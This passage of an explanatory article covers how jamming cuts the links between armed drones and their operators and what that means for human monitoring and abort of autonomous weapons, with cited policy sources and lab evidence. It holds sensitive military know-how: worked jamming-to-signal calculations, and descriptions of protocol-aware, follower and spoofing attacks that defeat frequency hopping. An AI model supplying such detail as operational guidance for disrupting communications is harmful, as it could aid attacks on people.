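# Electromagnetic warfare and the loss of real-time communications with unmanned and autonomous weapons

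## The links between a drone and its operator

Electromagnetic warfare, still often called by its older name, electronic warfare, is the military use of electromagnetic energy to attack, protect or exploit signals. Radios, radars, satellite navigation receivers and data links all use the electromagnetic spectrum, and each side in a war tries to keep using it while disrupting the enemy's use. Most armed drones depend on a distant operator, who watches the target on video sent by radio and steers or stops the attack by radio. An enemy who can disrupt those signals can cut the operator off from the drone.

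The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, divides electromagnetic warfare into electronic attack, which degrades or denies an enemy's use of the spectrum; electronic protection, which preserves access for friendly forces; and electronic warfare support, which identifies and catalogues emissions. The war in Ukraine offers examples of each. Russian forces jammed Ukrainian drones by transmitting energy that stopped receivers from recovering the wanted signal. According to New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023), they also took over AeroScope, a tracking tool that the Chinese drone maker DJI had intended for guarding sites such as government facilities, and used it to find Ukrainian drone pilots and direct artillery at them. Ukrainian pilots responded by switching off the data that AeroScope picks up. They also broadcast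 imitation drone signals, a form of spoofing, which means transmitting false signals that a receiver accepts as real.

A near-peer adversary is an opponent with military technology close to one's own, able to contest the radio spectrum over wide areas. American writers apply the term to China and Russia. An earlier US Senate hearing treated the two as "near-peer rivals", whereas Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders (2025), in *Competitive Elements and Tool Sets*, call China the true near-peer and describe Russia as an acute but transient rival, much weakened by its war. Both countries are near-peers in their ability to contest the spectrum. The Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare* credits both with systems intended to keep US forces from using radio and satellite communications. A near-peer can make interference routine along a whole front, while a militia with one jammer may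 disrupt a few flights.

A first-person-view drone is a small, cheap aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot flies into the target while looking through its camera. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as keeping a person in charge. They say the operator authorises each strike, follows the flight over a two-way data link, and can "wave off" the attack if conditions change. Bode and Watts warn that open sources reveal little about how good that control is in practice.

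### One attack flight, channel by channel

When a soldier flies a first-person-view drone at a vehicle a few kilometres away, two links connect them. The command link, or uplink, carries the soldier's control-stick movements to the drone throughout the flight, along with any instruction to break off. The video feed, or downlink, sends the drone's picture back to the soldier. Status data travel with the picture, including battery charge, height, heading and the strength of the signal the drone is receiving. The soldier also relies on these data to confirm that an order has reached the drone.

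In satellite navigation, a receiver on the drone picks up signals from satellites (GPS is the American system) and computes the drone's position from them. This doesn't use the link to the soldier, who sees the position on a screen only because the drone's status data include it.

On the way out, the soldier steers by the picture, the reported position, or both. Over the target area, the soldier relies mostly on the picture, comparing it with the description in the briefing and choosing a particular vehicle. This is target selection, the decision to attack a particular object or group, and in this flight the soldier makes it from the ground. The drone then dives, and the soldier keeps correcting its course until the picture cuts out at impact.

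In an article published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, the army officer Matthew Corbett writes that all but a few unmanned systems need people to handle flight control, navigation, the camera and payload, and terminal guidance (steering during the last part of the flight). A jammer that cuts the control link therefore stops the operator from doing any of these. A loitering munition usually needs less from its operator because its autopilot keeps it in the air. The operator can send occasional instructions instead of a continuous stream, and losing the link for several seconds while the munition circles may have no effect. A gap of the same length during a first-person-view drone's dive will probably make the attack fail.

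A "jammed" weapon may be one that can no longer determine its position or one that has lost contact with its operator. New America describes an example of each. The United States and its allies supplied Ukraine with JDAM bombs and Excalibur artillery shells, which use GPS to steer themselves to a location. These weapons lost accuracy when Russia brought in GPS jammers, though Ukrainian crews changed their technique and were reportedly hitting targets again by late 2023. Nobody pilots such a shell after firing, so there was no operator's link to jam. Ukrainian drone pilots, however, lost the signal to their aircraft and watched them drop from the sky. Those pilots had lost contact whether or not the drones could still receive satellite signals.

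The remedies differ too. Corbett describes drones that could navigate without GPS by using onboard motion sensors and mapping their surroundings, but this would not give anyone a view of the target. A fibre-optic cable trailing behind the drone protects the operator's link from jamming but does not protect satellite reception, though a pilot with a good picture can often fly on without it by recognising roads and tree lines. The two losses compound each other when a drone that has lost its operator has instructions to fly home but no reliable position from which to work out the route.

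### Monitoring and intervention

Contact with a weapon gives a person two abilities. Monitoring is the ability to observe what the weapon is doing in time to matter, and it needs the downlink. Intervention is the ability to change or stop what the weapon is doing. If the reason for stopping lies at the target (a bus has pulled up beside the vehicle, or the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance), intervention needs the downlink to show the reason, the uplink to carry the order, and enough time for both. The condition on time is simple to write down:

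*delay of the picture + time to recognise and decide + delay of the order + time for the drone to respond < time left before impact*

In an example with invented figures, a drone 100 metres from its target and closing at 25 metres a second will reach it in four seconds. If the video arrives half a second late, the operator takes two seconds to notice a bus near the target and react, and the order takes another half-second to reach the drone, the drone has one second left to pull away. If it needs two, the operator can't stop the strike, even though the video and command links are both working perfectly. Every attack has a point after which it can't be aborted, and any added delay moves that point earlier.

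Either link can fail while the other works, because jamming acts on receivers and the two receivers are in different places. The one for orders is on the drone, and the one for the picture is beside the operator. There are therefore four possible combinations of working and failed links.

| Links working | What the operator can observe | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The target area, and whether the drone responds to orders | Steer, choose or change the target, break off, as long as time remains |
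| Video feed only | The target area, possibly up to impact | Nothing to this weapon; perhaps warn people nearby or hold back the next one |
| Command link only | Nothing current | Send simple orders blind, such as "break off" or "return", if the design provides for them |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing; the drone follows its stored instructions |

A link is degraded when only one direction works or when data arrive late or broken. It is lost when no usable data pass in either direction.

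The command-only state complicates the rule that intervention needs both links, because an operator who has lost the picture can still order the weapon to break off, and the order may well get through. But the only reason for the order would be the lost picture, not anything happening at the target. A commander could make it a standing rule to break off whenever the picture is lost, which would be cautious but would also give the enemy an easy way to turn attacks back. The operator also cannot be sure that the order worked, because confirmation would have to come back over the missing downlink. For the same reason, an operator who loses the picture cannot tell at that moment whether the command link has survived.

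An operator who has only the video link can watch the weapon but cannot influence it. The video may be clear enough to show afterwards exactly what the weapon hit. Evidence that an operator had "eyes on" a target throughout an attack therefore shows that the operator was monitoring it, but does not establish that anyone could have stopped it.

### In, on and out of the loop

People debating autonomous weapons often describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to the US policy category of semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to autonomous weapons that operate without such supervision.

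These phrases have no official standing. Horowitz (2025), who earlier ran the Pentagon office responsible for its policy on autonomous weapons, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators keep citing an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Before the latest revision of that policy, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* also noted that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

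The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, bases its official definitions on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The weapon itself may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and home in on the target. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, even though no one controls them after launch. A specific target group must be a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

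The boundary of that definition is unclear. Noah Tan gives a hypothetical example in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article written after a 2026 White House memorandum ordered a review of the directive within 90 days. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, as members of a group that a person did select.

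An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, while the Department of Defense's glossary treats them as a subset of autonomous weapons. The glossary's classification better suits weapons under jamming, because jamming can prevent operators from intervening while leaving the weapon able to attack.

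An ordinary first-person-view drone arguably fits none of these categories, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. If the same drone had onboard guidance to finish its dive after the signal drops, it would seem to count as a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, provided a person chose the target.

The categories also depend on how a force uses a weapon. Tan reports that the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under supervision, with an "operator on the loop", while the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final call on each target. The two arrangements may look alike to the operator when the link is good. If the link fails, a weapon that needs approval for each attack will not attack, but one that attacks unless an operator vetoes it will go ahead, except where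 its designers have programmed it to break off when contact drops.

The arrangements these three phrases describe do not depend on radio to the same degree. A human can be in the loop of a missile that has no data link, because the human selects the target before launch. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no link by definition. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes "on the loop" as meaning that operators can both monitor an engagement and halt it. With a remote drone, they can do this only while the video feed and command link both work and there is still time to intervene. A supervisor with only the video feed can watch the engagement but not halt it, and one with only the command link can order a halt but cannot see the engagement.

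Under the official definition, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement even when the weapon has failed, and the Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A ship's crew can meet that standard when a cable connects the console to a defensive gun a few metres away. But an order to stop a drone on the far side of a front line has to travel over the channel that the enemy is jamming. Because the category depends on the weapon's design, the weapon is still officially "supervised" after the link is lost and nobody is supervising it.

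## How jamming overpowers a radio link

A radio receiver has to recover a faint signal from everything that reaches its antenna. Jamming adds energy that the receiver cannot separate from that signal, so it misreads some of the ones and zeros. Digital links carry extra data for correcting errors, and light jamming may only freeze a few patches of the operator's picture. Under heavier jamming there are too many errors to correct, and the receiver discards whole messages. It may also lose the timing it shares with the transmitter, in which case it recovers nothing.

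How badly jamming disrupts a link depends on the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), the jamming power divided by the wanted signal power, both measured at the receiver. *Objective 3.10*, a lesson from an undergraduate engineering course, compares jamming to the home crowd at a football game shouting so that the visiting team can't hear its quarterback call the play. Whether his teammates hear him depends on how loud he and the crowd are where they stand.

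Each receiver tolerates jamming up to a certain ratio of jamming to signal strength, which depends on its design. In one of the lesson's hypothetical problems, an aircraft jams the radio of a missile site 75 km away. The jamming arrives about 15 times stronger than the wanted signal, but the site still receives its messages because its radio tolerates a ratio of nearly 17. When the aircraft closes to 50 km, the ratio rises to 34 and the link fails. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), an article in the trade journal JED, instead treats jamming as effective once it is as strong as the signal. This rule is fair for a plain radio but underestimates how much jamming a radio with built-in protection can withstand.

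### The ratio in free space

In free space, with no ground or obstacles to disturb the waves, a transmitter's power spreads over an ever larger sphere. The power reaching a receiver therefore falls with the square of the distance, so that doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. Dividing the jammer's received power by the wanted transmitter's gives the ratio. The wavelength cancels out, and so does the gain of the receiving antenna if it receives equally well from both directions. That leaves:

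*J/S = (Pj·Gj / Ps·Gs) × (ds/dj)²*

- Pj and Ps are the power that the jammer and the wanted transmitter send out.
- Gj and Gs are their antenna gains: how strongly each antenna concentrates power towards the receiver, compared with one that radiates equally in all directions.
- ds is the distance from the wanted transmitter to the receiver.
- dj is the distance from the jammer to the receiver.

The formula assumes that all the jammer's power falls inside the channel the receiver is using.

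Engineers usually express the jamming-to-signal ratio in decibels (dB), calculated as ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, 10 is 10 dB, 100 is 20 dB and 1,000 is 30 dB. Doubling the ratio adds about 3 dB. A negative figure means that the signal is stronger than the jamming. Decibels let engineers add the gains and losses along a link instead of multiplying them.

If a 1-watt control station is 10 km from a drone, a 10-watt jammer is 1 km from it, and the antenna gains are equal, the ratio of jamming power to control-signal power at the drone is (10/1) × (10/1)² = 1,000, or 30 dB. The jammer's shorter distance accounts for a factor of 100 and its higher power for the remaining factor of 10. At the same distance, a 0.1-watt jammer's signal would still be ten times stronger at the drone than the operator's.

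### Why contact fails near the target

Defenders tend to put jammers beside whatever they want to protect. Suppose the jammer in the example is next to the target, 11 km from the control station, and the drone flies straight towards it. When the drone is 1 km from its operator, the ratio of jamming to signal is −10 dB and the jammer has little effect. The ratio rises to 10 dB halfway there, 30 dB with 1 km to go and 51 dB at 100 metres from the target, because the operator's signal weakens as the jamming gets stronger.

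If the drone's receiver tolerates 20 dB, the command link fails about 2.6 km from the jammer. At 25 metres a second, the drone would need another 106 seconds to reach the target, and the operator could not order it to break off in that time. The operator would normally get the first close look at the target during those seconds. A jammer along the route would reduce oversight less, because the drone could fly past it and regain contact before the attack.

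Nahorniuk (2026), in *Methods for Calculating the Radio Jamming Zones of Jamming Transmitters*, worked out the shape of the zone where a drone loses its command link. For a jammer that radiates equally in all directions, the zone is a sphere centred beyond the jammer from the control station. In the paper's example, the sphere extends 2.6 km from the jammer towards the control station and 5.1 km on the far side, where the station's signal is weaker. A drone that flies past the target and turns back for a second attempt therefore stays out of contact for longer.

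When the jammer is strong enough or the receiver weak enough, the link works only inside a sphere around the operator and is jammed everywhere else. This would happen if the drone's receiver tolerated only 0 dB. Nahorniuk checked his results against published ranges for short-range jammers, not against test flights, and his formulas leave out terrain, so they predict the shape of a jammed zone better than its exact edge.

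### Two receivers, two ratios

David Adamy writes that "you can only jam the receiver" (*EW 102*, textbook extract on GlobalSpec). The drone receives the command link and the operator's ground station receives the video feed, so each link has its own jamming-to-signal ratio.

In the example, suppose the drone sends video at 1 watt and the jammer puts 10 watts into each of the two channels. As the drone approaches, the two ratios change very differently.

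| Drone to operator | Drone to jammer | J/S at the drone (command link) | J/S at the operator (video feed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 km | −10 dB | −11 dB |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 km | 10 dB | 4 dB |
| 8 km | 3 km | 19 dB | 7 dB |
| 10 km | 1 km | 30 dB | 9 dB |
| 10.9 km | 0.1 km | 51 dB | 10 dB |

The jammer stays the same distance from the operator, so the jamming-to-signal ratio at the operator's receiver rises only because the drone's signal weakens with distance. If both receivers tolerate a ratio of 20 dB, the operator loses the command link but keeps receiving video throughout the drone's approach. A jammer near the operator, or on an aircraft with a clear view of the ground station, would instead block the video and leave the command link working.

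JED ranks complete silence as the jamming crew's best outcome and a link that works in only one direction as the second best. Its article also warns that a crew may report success when the two radios are close enough to communicate despite the jamming. The Department of the Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) describes a tank company whose crews can still talk to each other because they are close together, while jamming drowns out their distant command post. Similarly, a group of drones could stay in touch with one another after losing contact with their operator.

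### Ground, hills and horizon

Near the ground, part of each signal reflects off the surface and partly cancels the part that travels directly. In JED's formula for this case, received power falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the second, and doubling an antenna's height quadruples the received power. If this formula applied to both paths in the worked example, with the jammer's and operator's antennas at equal heights, the ratio at 1 km would be 50 dB instead of 30 dB. A drone well above the ground is closer to the free-space case, while one flying just above the ground is closer to the fourth-power case.

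Obstacles can matter more than either formula. The Department of the Army points out that a jammer needs a line of sight to the receiver. The operator usually needs one too. *Objective 3.10* gives a rule of thumb that, over level ground, the range in miles is the square root of twice one antenna's height in feet plus the square root of twice the other's. An operator's antenna 8 feet up and a drone at 200 feet can be 24 miles apart. If the drone drops to 8 feet, the range falls to 8 miles.

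That would still cover the 11 km of the example, but real ground is seldom level and bare. The operator's line of sight to a target that far away is almost horizontal. A 10-metre row of trees in front of the target will hide the drone once it drops below roughly that height, just as the jammer beside the target has its clearest path to the drone. Contact can therefore break at the end of a dive even without jamming. A hill can also shield the drone from the jammer until late in the approach. Obstacles weaken a link in both directions, whereas jamming may break only one.

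### Kinds of interference

Broadband jamming, also called barrage jamming, covers many channels at once, so the crew does not need to know which one the drone is using. But it affects every radio on those channels, including those on the jammer's own side, and puts less power into each channel. If the 10-watt jammer divides its output evenly over 100 channels, each gets a tenth of a watt, and the ratio at the drone drops from 30 dB to 10 dB. Narrowband or spot jamming puts all the power into one channel. It is much stronger there and does not affect links on other channels, but the crew has to find the right channel, and the drone can escape by changing to another.

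Some jammers are designed to avoid that trade-off. A sweep jammer moves its signal quickly across the band, so it interrupts the link briefly and repeatedly, and some data still get through. A follower jammer stays silent until it detects a transmission, then jams that channel. Because it transmits less often, it is harder to locate.

*Ultra-CAN* (2026), which proposes a new receiver for drone networks, compares these methods against a modelled link that hops among eight channels. Barrage jamming overlaps every burst of data, jamming fixed on a quarter of the band overlaps a quarter of the bursts, and sweep jamming overlaps about one in eight. For a follower jammer, the share depends on how quickly it reacts and how often the radio hops. If the radio sends four bursts before it hops and the jammer needs one burst to react, the jammer can hit the other three. If the radio hops after every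 burst, the jammer is always too late. These shares measure only how often jamming and signal overlap, and a barrage that overlaps every burst may still be too weak to disrupt any of them.

Protocol-aware jamming exploits the rules two radios use to organise their messages, such as how a message begins and which channel comes next. The jammer imitates the link's own signals or attacks the parts of a message that are essential to the receiver. The Department of the Army gives an example from voice radio, in which a tone resembling the opening of a secure transmission leaves every radio in the network stuck in receive mode, so the jammer doesn't have to overpower the conversation that would have followed.

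Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec built a protocol-aware jammer from a software-defined radio (a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer program) and tested it on two drone remote-control systems. According to the survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), it disrupted them better than a sweep jammer at low jamming-to-signal ratios. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)* (2020) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the method was more efficient than jamming with a simple tone. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which protocol-aware jammers cut drone control links at much lower ratios than broadband jammers, though their own test used only a tone.

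It is plausible that a jammer needs less power when it knows where a link is vulnerable. Both remote-control systems spread their signals or shifted between channels, so the result is also evidence that hopping alone does not defeat a jammer. But the tests covered two off-the-shelf systems before 2020, so they are a poor guide to how much power an enemy would save against a military radio with a secret protocol.

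Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, distinguish jamming that buries a signal from deceptive interference, which imitates one. An attacker may forge a command, or record a genuine one and resend it later. Low power may be enough if the receiver accepts the command, and the link then appears to work normally while the drone obeys the attacker. The usual protection is authentication, a coded proof that a command came from the operator and is not an old one repeated. Authentication stops forged commands but does not protect against noise, which can still keep real commands from getting through.

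A radio link can fail without an attack. Yang and colleagues note that drones flying close together interfere with one another and that this is hard to distinguish from enemy jamming. An operator who mistakes it for jamming may increase transmission power and worsen the interference for everyone nearby.

### Spreading the signal

In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump together between channels in an order that looks random to anyone without the code. A jammer has to cover all the channels weakly, attack a few and miss most of the data, or react quickly enough to follow the hops. The Department of the Army considers hopping useful but warns that some advanced opponents can jam radios that use it. Its manual also suggests leaving dummy stations on a jammed channel so that the enemy doesn't notice the real traffic has moved.

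In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter multiplies the data by a fast code, which spreads the signal over a much wider band. The receiver applies the same code to restore the signal to its original width. The jamming doesn't match the code, so this step spreads it out, and a filter then removes most of it.

This advantage, called processing gain, is roughly the bandwidth of the spread signal divided by the bandwidth the data alone would need. Spreading by a factor of 100 gives a gain of 20 dB. In the worked example, the jamming arrives 30 dB stronger than the signal, so it is still ten times stronger after processing, and the link fails. Spreading by a factor of 1,000 gives 30 dB, which would make the two equally strong after processing.

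If an unprotected receiver fails at a jamming-to-signal ratio of 0 dB, a spread-spectrum receiver can tolerate a ratio equal to its processing gain. With a gain of 20 dB, the drone loses its link 2.6 km from the jammer. With 30 dB it gets to within 1 km, and with 40 dB to within about 340 metres, which is some 13 seconds from the target at 25 metres a second. Each tenfold increase in spreading cuts the remaining distance to roughly a third, so spreading delays the loss of contact but does not rule it out.

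The main drawback of spreading is that it reduces how much data a band of fixed width can carry, so live video cannot be spread as much as short commands. If a video feed needs 100 times as much data as the commands, and the commands get 30 dB of processing gain, the video gets only 10 dB from the same width of band. In the example that is just enough, because the ratio at the operator peaks at about 10 dB. A slightly stronger jammer would block the video unless the drone sent a coarser picture or fewer frames.

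Spreading also requires both ends to keep their codes synchronised, which can delay the start of a transmission. Opinions differ on whether it is practical for small drones. The textbook chapter *Exposing UAS Vulnerabilities via Electronic Warfare (EW)* warns that the equipment may not be cost-effective on them. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, rate both hopping and direct-sequence spreading as light, widely used and highly suitable for small drones. The newer judgement looks right for basic versions, since ordinary remote controls already have them. Sharifi and colleagues add that jammers able to sense hopping patterns or message timing can get round these techniques.

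### Antennas, power and relays

A directional antenna at the control station can concentrate its power towards the drone. If ten times as much power goes that way, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone falls by 10 dB. For signals from the drone to the ground, a directional antenna on the ground helps only if the drone and the jammer lie on different bearings. On the final approach to a defended target, their bearings are almost the same, so an operator who points the antenna at the drone also points it at the jammer.

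The drone has its operator behind it and the jammer in front, so an antenna that received well from behind and badly from ahead would suppress much of the jamming. However, a small drone tilts and turns constantly, so a fixed antenna would not stay pointed the right way. Arrays that steer their reception electronically could compensate, but they need extra antennas and circuits, and Sharifi and colleagues consider them too large and power-hungry for small drones.

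The simplest remedy for jamming is to transmit with more power. Raising the control station's power from 1 watt to 10 gains 10 dB. For a link with a 20 dB tolerance, this moves the point of failure from 2.6 km away from the jammer to 1 km. But the jamming crew can also raise its power, and a stronger video signal drains the drone's battery faster. More power also makes a transmitter easier to find. The Department of the Army lists higher power among the ways to overcome jamming, but tells units in normal operation to transmit with the least power that gets through, because an enemy who locates a radio can shell it. The same danger limits the jamming crew, which has to transmit at high power near the fighting.

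A relay shortens the distance that each signal has to travel. If a second drone with its own 1-watt transmitter flies directly between the operator and the attacking drone, 8 km from the operator, the attacker receives orders from 2 km away instead of 10. The jamming-to-signal ratio at the attacker then falls from 30 dB to 16 dB. At the relay, which is 3 km from the jammer, the ratio is 19 dB. Both are under the 20 dB tolerance, so the operator can still call off the attack at a point where the direct link would have failed. A relay flying high can also keep a line of sight over trees and hills. But the force has another aircraft to fly and possibly lose, each order takes slightly longer to arrive, and the enemy has another receiver to jam.

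A drone can also carry a second radio on a different band. Barajas and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot driving around a one-metre square while a nearby transmitter jammed its wireless link for five seconds. With a second link already connected, the robot regained contact in 141 milliseconds on average. A drone moving at 25 metres a second would cover about three and a half metres in that time. The test favoured the defence, however, because the jammer sent one steady tone on one band and left the other clear. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer able to follow the link from band to band could defeat the switch, and one strong enough to cover both bands at once would leave no clear band to switch to.

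## What an operator can see and stop over a degraded link

Most links degrade before they fail. A degraded link still carries some usable data. When data stops arriving, a short gap and a permanent loss look the same at first from both ends of the link. Designers therefore limit how long the drone waits without receiving data before it treats the link as lost.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a link that was degraded but not lost. In video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian first-person-view drone, a signal-loss warning appears several times early on. About a minute in, the drone locks on to a target, and onboard terminal guidance flies the rest of the attack. Such a warning normally means that the drone's own receiver has lost the signal, so the drone was probably still sending pictures at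 moments when it could not receive orders. The pilot may have had a less clear picture than the footage shows, since the interceptors used their own receiver and may have been closer to the drone.

### How the picture fails

An analogue video transmitter varies its radio signal with the brightness of the scene, so interference shows up directly as speckle. As the jamming gets stronger, the speckle thickens, the colour drops out, and the picture tears or rolls. The operator can judge how bad the interference is and may still make out a vehicle through it. Whatever remains visible is also current, because a simple analogue receiver does not store frames.

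Digital video saves capacity by sending a complete picture only occasionally and just the changes in between. Once there are too many errors to correct, the picture deteriorates abruptly. If a message goes missing, part of the image breaks into blocks, and later changes build on the faulty blocks until the next complete picture arrives. The video system used in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) could go 60 frames, or two seconds, between complete pictures. A drone at 100 km/h would fly 56 metres in that time. Some receivers freeze on the last good frame instead of showing the damaged image. Others wait for the missing data, so the picture is whole but late.

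Chen and colleagues showed that a shortage of capacity affects video before it affects commands. When they cut an emulated network's capacity by a quarter, video took 87 milliseconds to arrive while commands took 17, and more than 4% of the video data never arrived. In preliminary tests, a further cut froze the video so badly that nobody could finish the task, and the team dropped that setting from the experiment.

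An operator can tell when the screen goes blank but may mistake a frozen picture for a live one, especially from a munition circling high above a quiet road, where little would move anyway. If a bus arrives during the freeze, the operator still sees an empty road and has no reason to call off the attack. A freeze is easier to notice in a dive, when the target should be growing on the screen, but the operator has less time to notice it. A one-second delay in video that keeps moving is harder to detect than a freeze. Displaying the age of the latest frame would help, as would blanking the screen once that frame is too old to rely on.

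Some remote-control systems cover the delay with a predicted picture, computed from earlier frames and the vehicle's motion. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) cites a 20% gain in operating efficiency from such displays. They help with steering because a vehicle's own movement over the next fraction of a second is fairly predictable. But *Multi-Agent Video Prediction* (2026) warns that frames generated during an interruption cannot include a vehicle or pedestrian that enters the scene after the last real frame. When a weapon is over a target, a new arrival is the change most likely to give the operator a reason to stop the attack.

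### The time needed to stop an attack

Delays in stopping an attack can also be measured by how far the munition travels during them. A munition diving at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second.

| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
| The operator notices, understands and decides | 1.0 s | 27.8 m |
| The order reaches the munition | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
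| Total | 1.4 s | 38.9 m |
| Total with a one-second freeze | 2.4 s | 66.7 m |

If a bus appears when the munition is less than 39 metres from its target, the operator cannot stop the strike. If the picture freezes for a second just as the bus appears, that distance grows to about 67 metres. These figures do not include the time the munition takes to respond. If it needs half a second to pull clear, they become 53 and 81 metres.

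On the steady link, the operator's reaction accounts for 28 of the 39 metres, so a faster link would help little. With the one-second freeze, the link accounts for 39 of the 67 metres. One second is a short interruption. In the jamming test by Barajas and colleagues, the robot took seconds to regain contact when it had no second link ready. Each extra second adds another 28 metres.

Broken command data usually cause less delay than broken video, because an order to break off is short and the control station can repeat it. If jamming destroys half of all messages at random and the station sends the order 20 times a second, the chance that none gets through in half a second is about one in a thousand. If jamming blocks every message for a second, repetition does not help and the order arrives a second late.

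The one second allowed for the operator is the least certain figure in the calculation. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, recorded the eye movements and control inputs of 21 experienced pilots in a racing simulator and found that steering lagged gaze by 220 milliseconds on average. Those pilots were flying through gates they expected, on a course they repeated many times. An operator who has to recognise something unexpected and abandon an attack will be slower.

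Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group that wants Congress to require a five-second decision window, gives a much longer estimate. Citing research that includes a laboratory study of automated driving, it argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. With the same link delays, an operator who needed that long could not call off the weapon in its last 94 to 206 metres. These longer times are more realistic for someone who has just turned to an unfamiliar scene. An operator who has watched the target throughout the approach might react to a bus in a second, but would probably take longer to recognise a faint medical marking on a van.

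### Experiments with delayed and broken video

Most of the experimental evidence comes from surgical robots, cars and rovers. Chen and colleagues asked eight clinicians and eight engineering students to steer a wire through a model of the arteries leading to the head while watching it through a camera. The participants made 480 attempts of up to 150 seconds each, under 15 network conditions. Pushing the wire into the wrong place counted as an error.

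| Network condition | Successful attempts | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Good link | 30 of 32 | 0.56 |
| Delay of 300 milliseconds each way | 30 of 32 | 0.84 |
| 5% of data lost | 28 of 32 | 1.19 |
| Delay, data loss and low capacity combined | 25 of 32 | 1.91 |

Steady delay did little harm and had no statistically significant effect on completion times. Lost data reduced the participants' confidence more than their success. With 5% of data missing, all eight clinicians judged the link unacceptable for the task, although seven in eight attempts succeeded. An operator may therefore be able to complete an attack with a picture too poor to rely on for anything else. A high hit rate over a degraded link would not show that operators could see what they were hitting.

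Delay matters more to a driver, who has to keep steering, than to a surgeon, who can stop pushing the wire until the picture catches up. *A Delay Compensation Framework* reports that remote control gets worse once video delay exceeds 200 milliseconds, and that operators tend to oversteer because they see the effect of each correction too late. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that lane keeping in 180 simulated drives was reliable with video delays below 150 milliseconds but collapsed somewhere between 150 and 225, or at shorter delays if commands were also late. A computer program did the steering, however, and a person might have slowed down or learned to anticipate the delay.

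The evidence is mixed on how irregular delay affects operators. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of remote driving, says that long and variable delays make effective operation nearly impossible. Chen and colleagues varied the delay around an average of 200 milliseconds and found no significant effect on completion times. Their task was slow enough for people to compensate for the variation, so the review's finding probably applies better to a weapon's dive.

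Operators also need a minimum frame rate. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports an experiment in which operators explored an unfamiliar area with a rover that sent four, five or six frames a second. They took significantly longer to find target objects when the rate fell below five. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) cites an experiment in which players of a shooting game did up to seven times worse at four frames a second than at 30, and adds that the minimum usable rate probably rises with the speed of the task. A rover barely moves between frames, but a munition flying at 100 km/h travels more than five metres between frames at five frames a second, so that rate is unlikely to be enough for a pilot steering a dive.

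### How far the findings carry over to weapons

A late picture delays a drone pilot's response as much as a driver's. The effects of a degraded link should also run in the same direction for both, but the thresholds probably differ because they depend on speed and on whether the operator can pause. Emulated networks tend to drop data at random, whereas a jammer may block everything for one second and nothing the next. Soldiers under fire also work in worse conditions than laboratory volunteers.

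Trials on public roads are more realistic, but they have safety drivers who can take over, a safeguard that a munition lacks. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) followed 25 trained remote drivers over 14,292 km. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance, even though the remote drivers were trained and the conditions were planned.

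A larger gap is that the experiments measured only whether participants succeeded in reaching a target, staying in a lane or finding an object. To intervene, an operator must notice a reason not to reach the target and then give up an attack that is going well, which none of the experiments tested. They are therefore better evidence about whether a pilot can still hit a target over a poor link than about whether the pilot would stop an attack.

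### Watching several weapons at once

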